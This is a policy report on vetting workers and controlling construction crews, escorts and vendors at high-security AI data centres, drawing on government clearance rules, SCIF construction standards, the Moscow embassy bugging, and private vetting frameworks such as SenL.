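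The backlog has fallen from more than 725,000 pending investigations in June 2018, according to MacGlashing, to 98,000 in January 2026, though it has since risen. The council's main report gives 121,000 cases for the quarter ending in June, while its supplement gives more than 152,000, and neither document explains the difference. Either figure is roughly a fifth of the 2018 total, or less. Part of the fall is because the older totals included periodic reinvestigations, which the government has now largely abolished.

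Some of that work has returned as continuous-vetting alerts that need an investigator. The supplement says these grew from 9,000 to 27,000 cases in a single quarter and partly explain the recent rise in the backlog. The armed forces and other agencies also submitted more requests. The council warns that the larger backlog could slow investigations in the coming months.

### Eight years of reform

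The government began its Trusted Workforce 2.0 reforms in 2018, partly to deal with the backlog. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Transition Report* (2025) describes the first phase, which focused on reducing the backlog, as a success. The Performance Accountability Council's *FY26 Q1 Personnel Vetting QPR* (2026) reports that pending cases fell by 56% during 2025. By the end of March 2026, DCSA was completing the fastest 90% of Secret investigations in an average of 44 days and the fastest 90% of Top Secret investigations in 57, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *FY26 Q2 Personnel Vetting QPR* (2026). Investigations at both levels were last close to that speed in 2012.

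Other parts of the reform have only started. DCSA stopped offering periodic reinvestigations at the end of June, with a few exceptions. In April the FBI became the first agency to gain approval for investigations under new standards, which will eventually reduce five levels of investigation to three. A simpler questionnaire is in use, but DCSA had collected only a little over 300 by the end of June. Automated decisions on straightforward cases are available at 39 of a planned 68 agencies. The council rates its own progress as "fair" on three of its four goals and "poor" on the fourth, managing risk, because improvements to continuous vetting are late.

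The biggest failure is the project to replace the computer systems used for vetting. In 2015 hackers compromised the Office of Personnel Management's vetting files on more than 22 million people. The following year the Defense Department started building a new system, the National Background Investigation Services, which it expected to finish in 2019. After several missed deadlines, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency paused the project in 2024 and decided to modernise the old systems instead of replacing them entirely.

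The department spent $2.4 billion on the new and old systems up to 2024, and expects to spend another $2.2 billion by 2031. Czyz considers this cost estimate reliable but not the schedule, which has development finishing by September 2027. DCSA has not worked out which tasks would delay the whole project if they slipped. The end date for Trusted Workforce 2.0 has moved from 2026 to 2028, and at least 46% of the milestones that depend on the computer system slipped between April 2025 and January 2026. A company hiring for a site due to open in 2028 would be unwise to assume the government will meet its 40-day and 75-day targets by then.

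DCSA also hopes AI will speed up investigations. DiMolfetta (2026), in *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*, quotes an official who describes using AI for "little tiny decisions" that then go to a human. The average investigation in the same quarter still took weeks or months, so the time saved on individual tasks has not yet shown up in the overall figures. The larger gains may come at the decision stage, where DCSA plans to sort cases by risk and give adjudicators better software.

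### Why AI researchers and building crews fit badly

Only US citizens can receive clearances. A non-citizen can at most receive a limited access authorisation, the same narrow exception that applies to foreign founders. An older Defense Department provision, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Standards for access to classified information*, requires a designated official to find compelling reasons to grant access to the particular individual. An AI company could perhaps make that case for one irreplaceable engineer, but hardly for a whole research group.

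Many leading AI researchers in the United States come from abroad. *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (Metz and Tan, 2025) reports that all 11 researchers whom Meta first named to its Superintelligence Lab were immigrants, seven of them from China. An older report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that more than half of the US AI workforce was foreign-born. A white paper from the National Security Policy Center (2026) cites a 2025 study of 4,622 researchers who had published at top AI conferences. Chinese researchers made up 38% of that group, compared with 29% in 2020.

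The 38% figure covers researchers worldwide, so it does not give the Chinese share of staff at American companies. Birthplace figures also do not show how many people are ineligible, since some, like Lin, have become citizens. Historically, around 90% of Chinese researchers who came to the United States for a PhD stayed long term (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), so many had time to naturalise. A company planning classified work needs to know how many of its own key staff are citizens, and that could differ greatly from the national picture.

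ITIF's *AI Is Powering the US Economy, but Who's Powering AI* (2025) calls for a special visa category for foreign AI researchers. This kind of immigration reform would help companies hire them, but it would not make them any more eligible for a security clearance.

Citizens in the industry may also have complicated cases. Researchers may have parents abroad, property in another country or shares in a foreign start-up, and many live in states where cannabis is legal. None of these rules a person out, but each gives investigators more to verify and adjudicators more to weigh. There appear to be no public figures on how much time these factors add.

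For construction workers, the main problem is timing. An electrician might spend three months wiring a hall before moving to another site, but an average Secret clearance takes more than twice as long. To have her cleared on the first day, her employer would need to sponsor her about half a year ahead and find her unclassified work in the meantime. If she takes another job before the decision, she no longer has the post that justified the application. If she is cleared, she remains eligible for a set period after leaving classified work, so a later project may benefit if it also has a sponsor and needs her to see classified information.

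### How many workers are waiting at any time

A hypothetical site that needs 400 cleared workers and loses 25% of them a year has to replace 100 annually. If each replacement waits eight months for a clearance, an average of about 67 (100 × 8/12) are in process at any time.

A failure rate of 10% means that the site has to start about 111 cases a year to end up with 100 cleared people. If unsuccessful cases take as long as successful ones, the numbers are:

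| Average wait | Everyone succeeds | 10% fail |
|---|---|---|
| Eight months | 67 in process | 74 in process |
| Four months | 33 in process | 37 in process |

The wait therefore matters much more than the failure rate. Contractors currently wait eight months on average for a Top Secret clearance. At the Secret average of 197 days, the site would have about 54 people waiting if every applicant were eventually cleared.

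To keep 400 people at work, the site has to recruit before people leave and employ the extra recruits while they wait for clearance, or at least persuade them to wait for a start date. If it has only 400 posts and begins each replacement's clearance case on the day someone leaves, about 57 posts will be empty at any time and 343 people will be working. At a data centre that runs around the clock, those gaps could mean longer shifts or fewer people watching each other.

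Paying 67 recruits to wait for clearance would cost $6.7 million a year, assuming $100,000 each, which is very little for a site worth tens of billions. Keeping good candidates interested for eight months is harder, and even federal agencies have long queues. *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes one such queue at the US cybersecurity agency, which is trying to rebuild its workforce after cuts. The ban on building up a "cache" of cleared employees also limits how early a company can apply, so it would need to tie each early application to a vacancy it can realistically expect.

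Tarn can do little about how quickly the government clears people, but it has some control over how many people leave. Cutting annual turnover from 25% to 12.5% would reduce the number in process from 67 to 33, as much as halving the wait would.

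## Controlling construction crews, vendors and visitors on site

Most people who build and service a high-security AI data centre will never hold a security clearance, either because they do not need to see classified information or because they will finish the job before the government decides whether to grant one.

The site's operator therefore has to control what these people can do, whatever it knows about their backgrounds. It can limit where they go, search what they bring in, and have someone watch them while they work. These controls also give some protection against a spy who has passed every background check.

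### The construction security plan

The SCIF rules bring these controls together in a construction security plan. The site security manager, who is responsible for all security during construction, writes the plan, and the accrediting official must approve it before the owner awards a construction contract. According to Cushman & Wakefield, a property company, a memo of 4 May 2026 removed the planning mechanism behind the widely expected 2028 deadline but left the 2021 specifications (version 1.5.1) in force.

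A plan begins with basic facts, which SAME (2026), the Society of American Military Engineers, lists as the site security manager, a description of the project, its location, and the estimated start and completion dates. The plan also governs who may handle the drawings. SAME advises designers to tell contractors to "build to the drawings", not to "build to ICD 705". A plasterboard crew can follow a detailed drawing without interpreting an intelligence directive, and an inspector can check the wall against the drawing.

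For sites in the United States, the National Counterintelligence and Security Center recommends American companies that employ US citizens. Permanent residents and people with certain protected immigration statuses may also work on a SCIF, but the plan must explain how the builder will reduce the added risk. The specifications suggest identity checks, vehicle inspections, physical barriers, random searches at entry and exit, and signs listing banned items such as cameras. The plan must document whichever measures the site uses. The manager must also inspect the work periodically and report any violation to the accrediting official within three business days.

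**Construction surveillance technicians**, who are trained in both surveillance and the building trades, can watch uncleared workers for attempts to hide a device. **Cleared American guards** can control the gates, screen workers and vehicles, and inspect the site at random. *ICS 705-1* requires the technicians only on sites outside the United States where the builder does not use cleared contractors, but an accrediting official can still ask for them on an American site.

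### Stricter rules abroad

The specifications sort overseas sites into three categories by the local threat of technical spying and the building's vulnerability. Category III covers places with a low or medium threat, while Categories I and II cover more dangerous ones. The table shows the rules for sites outside US embassy compounds, which have additional State Department requirements.

| | United States | Category III | Categories I and II |
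|---|---|---|---|
| General construction | US companies, preferably using citizens | US citizens and firms, with exceptions at military sites | Same as Category III |
| Finish work | No clearance required | Americans with Secret clearances | Americans with Top Secret clearances |
| Surveillance of uncleared workers | If the accrediting official asks for it | From the start of SCIF construction or major utility work | Also covers earlier work on adjacent public or administrative areas |
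| Guards | Optional | Required | Required |
| General building materials | No special buying rules | Cleared Americans may pick up to 35% at random for the SCIF | The limit is 25% |

Finish work includes closing up walls, sealing plasterboard, fitting trim and painting. The crew doing it are the last people who can easily see or reach the space inside a wall, which is a good reason to require clearances for this stage even when uncleared workers built the frame.

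Random selection makes it harder for a spy to predict which bag of cement or length of pipe will end up in the secure area. The builder can exceed the percentage limit only if someone can inspect each item. Materials that site staff cannot inspect have to come through a secure supply route, either under constant escort or in containers that reveal tampering. If an escort loses sight of a shipment, the builder must treat it as compromised and keep it out of the SCIF. Approved materials then stay in a locked store controlled by cleared Americans.

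These buying rules don't suit AI equipment well. For items that can't be inspected, the specifications allow a cleared buyer abroad to choose at random from shop shelves. The buyer typically considers at least three suppliers and doesn't reveal what the items are for. Nobody can buy thousands of accelerators or a custom cooling plant this way, because few companies make them and the maker usually knows who the customer is. The owner has to rely more on checking the maker, guarding the shipment and testing the equipment on arrival.

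The lighter American rules make sense for an ordinary secure office, since a foreign intelligence service has much less freedom to operate in Virginia than in its own capital. They are less convincing for a site that expects a top-priority state operation, because the state could spend years getting someone a job with a local plasterboard firm. A private owner could follow the overseas practice and use a small, carefully vetted crew for finish work in the most sensitive rooms, but the owner of a government-accredited SCIF would need a waiver to exceed the standard.

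A private owner cannot copy all the checks used at overseas sites. When a site abroad uses non-US citizens, its security manager arranges searches of local police files and CIA records, but a company building a private data hall has no access to CIA records.

### The bugged embassy in Moscow

The US embassy in Moscow shows what can go wrong when the owner of a secure building loses control of its construction. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1969 to provide each other with sites for new embassies, and they settled the construction terms in 1972. The Los Angeles Times' *Millions Needed to Salvage New U.S. Moscow Embassy* reports that these terms let the Soviets use concrete cast in their own factories. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cleaning the Bug House* (2012), the State Department pointed out at the time that Soviet labour was cheaper.

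American officials expected the building to contain listening devices and thought they could deal with them later. "We had a strategy for finding it," the State Department's security chief said in testimony quoted in the Heritage Foundation's *The Crisis of Security at State*.

Construction of the new US embassy in Moscow began in 1979. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on Security at the United States Missions in Moscow* (1987) compares supervision there with supervision at the Soviet embassy site in Washington. In Moscow, 20 to 30 US Navy construction troops watched 600 to 800 Soviet labourers, or one for every 20 to 40 workers. In Washington, about 30 Soviet staff supervised an average of 100 American workers, or roughly one for every three.

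The Soviets also poured all their concrete on site, inspected every material and often stopped work when they had questions. An architect who helped design their complex wrote in the Washington Post that they X-rayed "each inch of steel the night before it was put up", after finding American bugs in the residential buildings (Los Angeles Times, 1987). In Moscow, the Americans accepted factory-made concrete without supervising its production and put the schedule first. Their blueprints labelled almost every office with its purpose, so the Soviets knew which rooms would be sensitive. "Mishaps" quickly disabled the perimeter sensors and cameras.

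Soviet workers hid a large surveillance system in the building's structure. They turned steel reinforcing bars into transmitters and added loose diodes, wrenches and other junk to the concrete to confuse scanners. American investigators had strong indications of the bugging by 1982, but Soviet workers stayed on the site until August 1985, when the building was 65% complete.

The Senate committee recommended demolishing the building, but the government removed only the upper floors and built four new ones and a penthouse on top of what remained. This time its contractors needed Top Secret clearances, and armed American guards escorted materials into Russia from Finland. Staff would do sensitive work upstairs and use the lower floors for public business. The embassy opened in May 2000 at a cost of more than $370 million, compared with an original budget of $65 million for the office building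 (neither figure is adjusted for inflation).

An AI company is unlikely to face conditions this bad in the United States, where no hostile government controls its entire workforce and its concrete suppliers. But searching a finished building would still be a poor substitute for watching the work, especially if the search meant draining coolant pipes and dismantling power equipment. Prefabrication creates the same problem as it did in Moscow, because guards at the site can't watch wall panels or power units being assembled elsewhere. The owner may therefore need an inspector at the factory.

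Guards also need oversight. In December 1986 Clayton Lonetree, a Marine guard at the existing Moscow embassy, revealed that he had helped the KGB obtain classified material. The alarm system there depended on a single Marine at the main post, and the committee concluded that the Soviets could expose the whole embassy by compromising very few people. A data centre can reduce this risk by sending alarms and door records to a second team that the guards on duty do not control.

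### Thousands of workers beside a running data hall

Large AI construction sites have far more workers than the Moscow embassy did. A security contractor at a 2026 industry panel described some data-centre sites as "like small cities" with 5,000 to 7,000 workers (SecurityInfoWatch, *Data Center Hyper Growth Is Outpacing Security Execution, ISC West Panel Says*, 2026). Watching 6,000 workers as closely as the Soviets watched theirs in Washington would take 1,800 people. Even the thin supervision that failed in Moscow would take 150 to 300.

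Good workers are already hard to find. The panellists said that two-thirds of data centres are being built in remote places, where highly skilled workers can be especially scarce, and that people travel to the sites from all over the country. These are impressions from companies that sell security products and services, not official labour statistics. Still, a contractor that cannot fill its crews will find it hard to turn people away over minor doubts, and gate staff will deal with many strangers.

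Subcontracting makes mistakes harder to control. There appear to be no official figures on how many layers of subcontractors a typical AI site uses. The same panellist described how one technician or subcontractor can repeat an installation error 60 or 70 times. If a crew seals cable openings incorrectly throughout a hall, an inspector who finds the first few bad seals may reasonably blame poor training, and a saboteur on the crew could then pass off a deliberate bad seal as another mistake. The owner can reduce this risk by inspecting the first example of each job before the crew repeats it.

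The panel also mentioned badges that stay active after their holders have finished work. Requiring a badge to expire with the subcontract, unless a named manager renews it, would limit how long it stays active when someone forgets to report a departure.

Many owners start using one half of a site while still building the other. Thousands of contractors may then work next to halls that already hold valuable models. Builders renovating a SCIF must put up barriers that keep workers away from normal operations and block their view. An AI site needs similar barriers, and someone must control the shared pipes, cable routes and power equipment that pass through them.

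If a second hall will eventually join the protected network, the owner should control access to it from the beginning, even though it will be an empty shell for months. Under the overseas SCIF rules, a builder who expands a secure area into space that nobody has controlled at the Secret level must first carry out "maximum demolition" there, and the expanded area needs a technical search for hidden devices. Private owners don't have to follow these rules, but the same concern applies to a data hall.

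The owner is mainly responsible for these decisions. As of April, the Trump administration had not indicated it wanted new security requirements specific to data centres, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026). The article also cites an industry survey in which more than half of data-centre professionals named human threats, from inside or outside, as the biggest risk to their infrastructure.

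### How many escorts would the SL5 draft need?

Under the SL5 draft, only staff with SenL-5 status, the highest level of private vetting, may enter protected zones without an escort. These zones are the areas where people may process or store a company's most sensitive information. Thiergart and colleagues want a SenL-5 holder to escort everyone else continuously, including visiting vendors and the company's own SenL-4 staff, and to log everything they do. At least two authorised people must be present at all times, which makes it harder for a corrupt employee to act alone.

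The draft sets no ratio of escorts to visitors. The SCIF rules for overseas sites leave this to the site security manager, who decides case by case and records the ratio in the plan.

Suppose 500 people who need an escort enter the protected zones each day, 250 on each of two shifts. If the site runs seven days a week and each escort works five, the site has to employ 1.4 escorts for every daily post.

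| Escorts to entrants | Escorts on each shift | Escorts each day | Escorts employed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 84 | 168 | 236 |
| 1 to 5 | 50 | 100 | 140 |
| 1 to 10 | 25 | 50 | 70 |

These are minimum figures, with no allowance for meal breaks, holidays or illness. The two-person rule would double them if every group worked in a separate room, because each room would need a second authorised person. Two escorts may satisfy the rule for several groups sharing one large hall.

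The right ratio of escorts to workers depends on the job. One escort may be able to watch ten electricians pulling cable through the same trench, but not ten technicians working behind ten different racks. Planning work so that escorted people stay together may save more staff than loosening the ratio, and it weakens security less. The owner can also design the site so that fewer people need to enter.

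At an assumed $100,000 each, 236 escorts would cost $23.6 million a year, which is small compared with the cost of a full-scale site. Finding that many people who can pass the company's strictest vetting would be harder. Some of RAND's specialists wanted to limit access to model weights to the low tens of people, yet even the loosest ratio here requires 70 escorts. The company would need to give escorts SenL-5 status without access to the weights. Otherwise, the group with access would grow while the company was trying to shrink it.

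The escort rule also leaves a gap during construction. A half-built hall contains no protected information, so the rule arguably does not apply until the owner is ready to bring some in. By then, the walls are closed and most of the construction crews have gone. The owner needs a separate rule for the building phase, and construction surveillance technicians may work better than escorts because each can watch a whole work area.

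### The Pentagon's digital escorts

An escort also has to understand what the person being escorted is doing. In July 2025 ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, revealed that Microsoft had been using engineers in China to help maintain Defense Department cloud systems for nearly a decade. The systems held some of the department's most sensitive unclassified data, including material that directly supports military operations.

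The department required people handling this data to be US citizens, US nationals or permanent residents. Microsoft got round this rule by hiring "digital escorts", Americans with security clearances who worked between foreign engineers and the government's computers. An engineer in China would take on a repair request and meet an escort in a video call. The engineer would send the necessary commands, and the escort would copy them into the government system.

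Many escorts could not tell whether the commands were safe. Insight Global, one of the staffing companies that supplied them, ran a job advertisement that offered pay from $18 an hour and listed a Secret clearance as the main requirement and technical skills as preferred. Its team of about 50 escorts handled hundreds of interactions a month with Microsoft's staff in China. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who had worked on the system, said escorts would have "no idea" if a script with a harmless name such as "fix_servers.sh" did something malicious.

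Microsoft replied that its global staff had no direct access to customer data or systems, that escorts received specific training, and that an internal review process checked requests. Insight Global said it assessed candidates' technical abilities. Erickson said the engineers could disrupt only a limited range of systems, and another former Microsoft employee argued that audit logs and other safeguards left minimal risk. ProPublica did not find that anyone had used the arrangement to attack the government, but noted that this would be hard to establish.

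It is also unclear how much the government knew. Microsoft said it had described the escorts in its authorisation documents. But ProPublica obtained a security plan that Microsoft submitted in 2025 and reported that it did not mention China-based or foreign engineers. ProPublica also reported that China-based staff had helped maintain cloud systems for parts of the Justice, Treasury and Commerce departments.

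Microsoft stopped using China-based engineers on Defense Department cloud systems within days of the first report. In August the Pentagon sent the company a letter of concern about a "breach of trust", opened an investigation into whether the engineers had compromised national security, and ordered an outside audit of the escort programme. ProPublica could not establish who would conduct the audit. According to ProPublica, department rules issued in September require foreign workers to come from "non-adversarial countries" and escorts to be "technically qualified" in the system they are giving access to. Companies must also log each command and the identities of the escort and the person escorted.

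In December 2025 Congress turned the ban into law. The law covers direct and indirect access by people from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and requires the defence secretary to brief Congress on the changes by June 2026 and then annually for three years. The Pentagon did not respond when ProPublica asked in December about the investigation and the audit. GovWin IQ's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* describes the ban, Section 1692, as applying to citizens of the four countries. On that reading, moving a Chinese engineer to an American office would not make the work legal.

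The ban removes the most obvious danger, but the requirement that escorts have technical skills probably matters more. An engineer from a permitted country, or an American recruited by a foreign intelligence service, could send the same malicious script to an unqualified escort. NIST's guidelines on maintenance in restricted offices already called for "technically qualified" escorts when Microsoft set up its system.

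Skilled escorts are expensive, and someone who fully understands a repair could often do it without the outside engineer. Indy Crowley, the Microsoft manager who negotiated with the government, told ProPublica that Pentagon officials had raised the possibility of hiring US citizens to maintain the cloud directly, and that Microsoft considered this too costly. An escort can know less than the engineer if the vendor submits the planned commands in advance for an expert to review and test on a spare machine. The escort then needs enough skill to notice when the engineer departs from the plan, and the authority to stop the work.

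A high-security AI data centre could easily end up with a similar arrangement. Suppose a pump controller fails at night on an SL5 site, where the protected network has no outside connection. The manufacturer's engineer cannot log in, so they have to travel to the site or dictate instructions to someone there. A SenL-5 employee may be trustworthy but know nothing about pumps, and could overheat a hall by following a bad instruction. Since two authorised people have to be present anyway, the site should make sure one of them knows how the cooling system works.

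## Vetting staff when the government does not clear them

Suppose Tarn leases its next hall to an AI company that will keep only its own unclassified model weights there. Lin, the cooling technician from the earlier example, could do as much damage in this hall as in the one that holds Secret information, but no agency can sponsor her for a clearance. The AI company has to decide for itself whether to trust her and its own researchers.

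Foreign intelligence services have good reason to get their people hired. Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under George W. Bush, told a July hearing that China's Ministry of State Security would now be looking at frontier model companies (Defense One, 2026). *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that North Korean operatives have used stolen identities and AI-generated images to get American IT jobs.

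### The SenL framework

The SL5 Task Force's Sensitivity Levels (SenL) framework grades every job by its access to protected models and security-critical systems. Thiergart and colleagues call it the strongest feasible private approximation of a government clearance programme. Their March draft describes the five levels as follows, with each adding to the one before.

| Level | Who holds it | Checks and monitoring | What the employee agrees to |
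|---|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 | Staff with baseline corporate access | Disclosure form, periodic criminal-record checks, account audits; rescreening every 18 months | Standard non-disclosure agreement and notice of monitoring |
| SenL-2 | Not defined in the draft | As for SenL-1, with more frequent rescreening | As for SenL-1 |
| SenL-3 | Not defined in the draft | Deeper checks and closer monitoring | Reporting foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
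| SenL-4 | Staff who still need an escort in protected zones | Verified interviews with the employee and with references | Giving notice of travel; accepting the two-person rule |
| SenL-5 | Custodians of the model weights | Intensive monitoring of their work on the most restricted systems; rescreening every 13 months | Special custodian procedures; restrictions after leaving |

The draft leaves the finer definitions to a separate framework document from November 2025. That document also covers how to decide doubtful cases, what should trigger an investigation, and how to restrict people who start work before their vetting is finished. Outside developers also receive levels.

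Everyone, even at SenL-1, fills in a "Private SF-86", modelled on the federal questionnaire that Lin completed for her clearance. The company may check the answers only against sources that private employers can lawfully use. Asking this much of an office assistant with no access to models seems hard to justify.

Rescreening intervals vary less between levels than the framework's other requirements do. If a foreign service recruits a SenL-5 employee at a random moment, the next rescreening is on average six and a half months away, compared with nine months at SenL-1. A site with 400 SenL-5 staff, each rescreened every 13 months, would have to complete about 369 rescreenings a year. Between checks, the site therefore has to rely mainly on daily monitoring and the two-person rule. Thiergart and colleagues consider the two-person rule particularly important because private vetting is weak against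 sophisticated adversaries.

The SL5 Task Force has since reworded the screening requirement. Its *Personnel Screening*, apparently part of the web edition updated in June, describes two routes for people with unescorted access to weight enclaves. One is a formal partnership in which the government investigates staff and decides their cases under its own rules. The other is SenL, which a company can run alone. The new version describes the partnership as giving the strongest assurance but notes that it may need new legal authority, and it no longer mentions the Private SF-86. The task force's *Open Questions* still lists whether private vetting can be sufficient for SL5.

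### What a private employer cannot find out

A company can verify Lin's identity, degrees and past jobs, search court records, and talk to people who know her. It cannot search intelligence files for her name or ask whether one of her contacts works for a foreign intelligence service. If she lies on a federal questionnaire, she risks up to five years in prison under the general false-statements law, but if she lies on a Private SF-86, she would normally lose only the job.

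Gekker and colleagues go further and argue that commercial checks cannot identify vulnerability to blackmail, troubling foreign intelligence contacts or susceptibility to coercion. This is a fair criticism of the criminal-record and employment checks that most technology companies buy. But a credit report and a good interview could reveal serious debts, so SenL should find some of what ordinary checks miss. It is much less likely to find a hidden relationship with an intelligence officer.

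Even confirming a person's identity can be difficult. INSA, an association of intelligence professionals and contractors, notes in *Safeguarding National Security by Strengthening Identity Verification Procedures* (2026) that private employers have no equivalent of the government's identity standards. A company can reduce the risk of a false identity by requiring new staff to appear in person with original documents, which a remote impostor would struggle to do.

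Some spies will pass any of these checks, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rely mainly on compartmentalisation to guard against employees planted by a state. Their proposed staff measures become much more intrusive at higher levels. Whistleblower protection starts at level 2 and screening of new hires at level 3. Level 4 adds relationship reporting, strict travel policies, and compulsory holidays, during which a colleague may notice something odd in the absent person's work. Level 5 requires cleared staff or an equivalent check, no remote work on the protected research, and on-site living quarters. They describe even the cleared-staff requirement as an imperfect defence.

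### What employment law allows

An AI company cannot simply copy the government's vetting process, because it is subject to the same employment law as any other private employer. Four areas of law matter most.

The **Fair Credit Reporting Act** applies when an employer buys a background report from an outside agency. The employer must tell the applicant about the report in a separate document, get written permission, and provide a copy before rejecting the applicant because of it. A federal agency can delay these steps in some national security investigations, but a private company cannot. The act has lighter rules for investigating suspected misconduct by existing staff, and the company does not have to show the employee the report before acting on it.

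The **Employee Polygraph Protection Act** bars most private employers from requiring or requesting a lie-detector test. A company may ask an employee to take one while investigating a specific loss, such as one from industrial espionage or sabotage, if the employee had access to the property and the company reasonably suspects them of involvement. The act also exempts some security firms when they hire guards to protect sensitive facilities or proprietary information. Perhaps a contractor could therefore test a data centre's guards, while the AI company could not test the researchers who handle the weights.

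**Federal discrimination law** restricts employment decisions based on national origin or citizenship. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act bars national origin discrimination in hiring, firing and working conditions. The Immigration and Nationality Act separately bars citizenship discrimination in the hiring and firing of US citizens, refugees, people with asylum and most permanent residents. It makes an exception when a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires the discrimination.

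**California**, where most frontier AI companies have their headquarters, adds rules of its own. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* explains that the state's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA) gives applicants notice of the nature and scope of an outside investigation and a right to request the report. In *Written Testimony* to the Senate Judiciary Committee, former CIA officer Tom Lyons argues that this can stop companies from checking for foreign influence, because nobody should show a counterintelligence assessment to the candidate (Lyons, 2026).

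Other California laws conflict with particular parts of the SenL framework:

- Employers generally cannot ask about criminal convictions before making a conditional job offer.
- They cannot ask most applicants about past cannabis use. Lin had to disclose hers for the hall with Secret information, but the AI company could not ask about it for the hall next door.
- They cannot demand access to personal social media accounts, except in limited circumstances such as a misconduct investigation.
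- They can obtain credit reports only for certain jobs. These include jobs with access to trade secrets, so the rule probably allows credit checks on weight custodians but not on all SenL-1 staff.
- They generally cannot stop a former employee from joining a competitor. The SenL-5 restrictions after employment could require silence about the company's secrets, but not a year away from the industry.

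Thiergart and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They list monitoring under California's privacy and background-check laws, and under the Illinois law on biometric data, as an open question. A company with sites in several states would have to design a single vetting policy around the strictest state's laws or accept differences between sites.

### Barring one nationality from the weight enclave

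Suppose the AI company decides that China is its most serious threat and wants to bar all Chinese nationals from the weight enclave. The rule would affect staff differently depending on their immigration status.

Lin is a US citizen, so a rule based strictly on current nationality would not exclude her unless she had also kept Chinese citizenship, and China does not recognise dual nationality. If the company extended the rule to people born in China, it would discriminate by national origin, and Lin would have a strong Title VII claim.

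A Chinese engineer with a green card could probably complain under the immigration act if the company refused to hire him for the enclave because he is not a citizen. If he already worked for the company and it only took away his access, that act might not help him, since it covers hiring and firing but not assignments. He could still use Title VII. That law does not ban citizenship requirements as such, but a court could well treat excluding Chinese nationals while admitting French ones as national-origin discrimination.

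An engineer on a temporary work visa has less protection because the immigration act's ban on citizenship discrimination does not cover her. Title VII still protects her, so the company would again have to explain why it singled out one country.

The company's best defence would be Title VII's national security exception, which covers access to premises as well as jobs. But the exception requires a security programme under a federal statute or executive order, so a company's own SenL policy does not qualify, however closely it resembles a clearance system.

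Export law gives the company a narrower but much firmer basis for restricting access. Showing controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export to that person's country, so the company might have to keep the visa holder out until it obtained a licence. The rule does not apply to green-card holders, refugees or people with asylum, so it would not justify excluding the permanent resident.

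The government can also impose such a restriction overnight. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person, even one inside the United States, could use its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Just Security reports that Anthropic suspended both models worldwide, even for its own foreign staff, because it could not screen users by nationality. The department lifted the controls on 30 June.

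Without an order or licence requirement of this kind, a blanket ban would probably be unlawful. It would also miss Americans whom China had recruited and exclude many people with no connection to Chinese intelligence. Just Security suggests borrowing the arms export test, used in some cases, of whether a worker has "substantive contacts" with particular countries. These include regular travel there, continuing contact with the countries' agents, and business ties. The company could ask everyone who wants enclave access the same questions. Chinese staff might still fail more often, and the company would then need evidence that the questions were necessary for the job.

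### Three industries that can use government checks

Congress has already given some private employers access to government background checks. Nuclear plants, ports and laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens each use a different arrangement.

| | Nuclear power plants | Ports | Dangerous pathogens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | 10 CFR 73.56 and the Atomic Energy Act | Maritime Transportation Security Act | 2002 bioterrorism law and select-agent rules |
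| Government's part | FBI criminal-history check | Check of criminal, immigration and terrorism records | FBI security risk assessment |
| Who decides | The plant operator | Transportation Security Administration (TSA) | Health or agriculture department |
| Employer's part | Employment, credit, reputation and psychological checks, then observation at work | Checking the card and the reason for entry | Naming who needs access; suitability checks for the most dangerous agents |
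| Renewal | Five years, or three for certain sensitive jobs | Five years | At most three years |
| Short-term contractors | Full vetting or an escort; plants can reuse recent results | Workers take the card from job to job, or have an escort | Continuous escort for cleaners and repairers who could reach the agents |

The nuclear rule is the closest match for technicians and researchers. It covers anyone who can enter the protected parts of a plant or could affect its safety or security electronically, including from another location. An AI company needs the same coverage, because a researcher working remotely could do more harm than a visitor in the data hall. The plant operator is responsible for deciding who gets access and for monitoring their behaviour afterwards, while the FBI supplies records the operator could not get alone.

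Nuclear plants also vet short-term contractors, hundreds of whom may arrive for a few weeks when a reactor shuts down for refuelling. The industry shares vetting results, so someone who recently worked at another plant does not have to start from the beginning. AI companies would need a similar shared record, with a way for workers to correct mistakes that could otherwise shut them out of every site. They should also check the latest text of the nuclear rule before copying it, because a May 2025 executive order directed the nuclear regulator to revise its security requirements.

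The port system looks more practical for construction crews. The worker applies for a Transportation Worker Identification Credential (TWIC) and can use it with the next employer. An electrician who spends three months on each data centre could go through the process once every five years. A newly hired port worker whose card has not arrived can enter for a limited period if accompanied by a cardholder. However, the vetting for the card covers less than a nuclear plant's and does not check for debt or unexplained foreign income.

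The pathogen rules focus vetting on a small group. A boiler repairer, for example, doesn't need an FBI assessment if an approved person escorts them whenever they could reach the agents. This approach would suit weight custodians, but it would leave an AI site with the same shortage of escorts as the SL5 draft. The rules also tie a person's approval to a registered laboratory, although a scientist can ask the government to confirm their approval for a visit to another registered laboratory.

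The pathogen law bars nationals of countries that the United States designates as sponsors of terrorism, unless they are permanent residents. China is not on that list, but the law shows that Congress can require some exclusions that a private employer, like the company in the earlier example, could not safely impose on its own.

To copy any of these systems, Congress would have to define which AI sites and jobs the system would cover, let the sites' operators obtain FBI records, choose an agency to run it, and set up appeals. The first step is hard because data centres still have no critical-infrastructure designation and no agency responsible for them. Starting with guards may be easier, because a 2004 law already lets their employers request FBI criminal-history checks through participating states.

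Like the federal clearance process, all three systems can miss a spy with a clean record. Copying these systems would give AI companies more information about their staff, but not the foreign-intelligence checks that Gekker and colleagues want.

### What AI companies do now

Public documents give more detail on how companies control access to model weights than on how they vet the people with access. When Anthropic activated stronger protections for a new model in May 2025, it described limits on outbound data and two-person authorisation for access to weights. Its policy at the time did not require those protections to stop sophisticated insiders, such as staff with lasting access to systems that process weights. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework recommends security levels based on RAND's scale. These levels imply staff measures but do not show which checks the company carries out.

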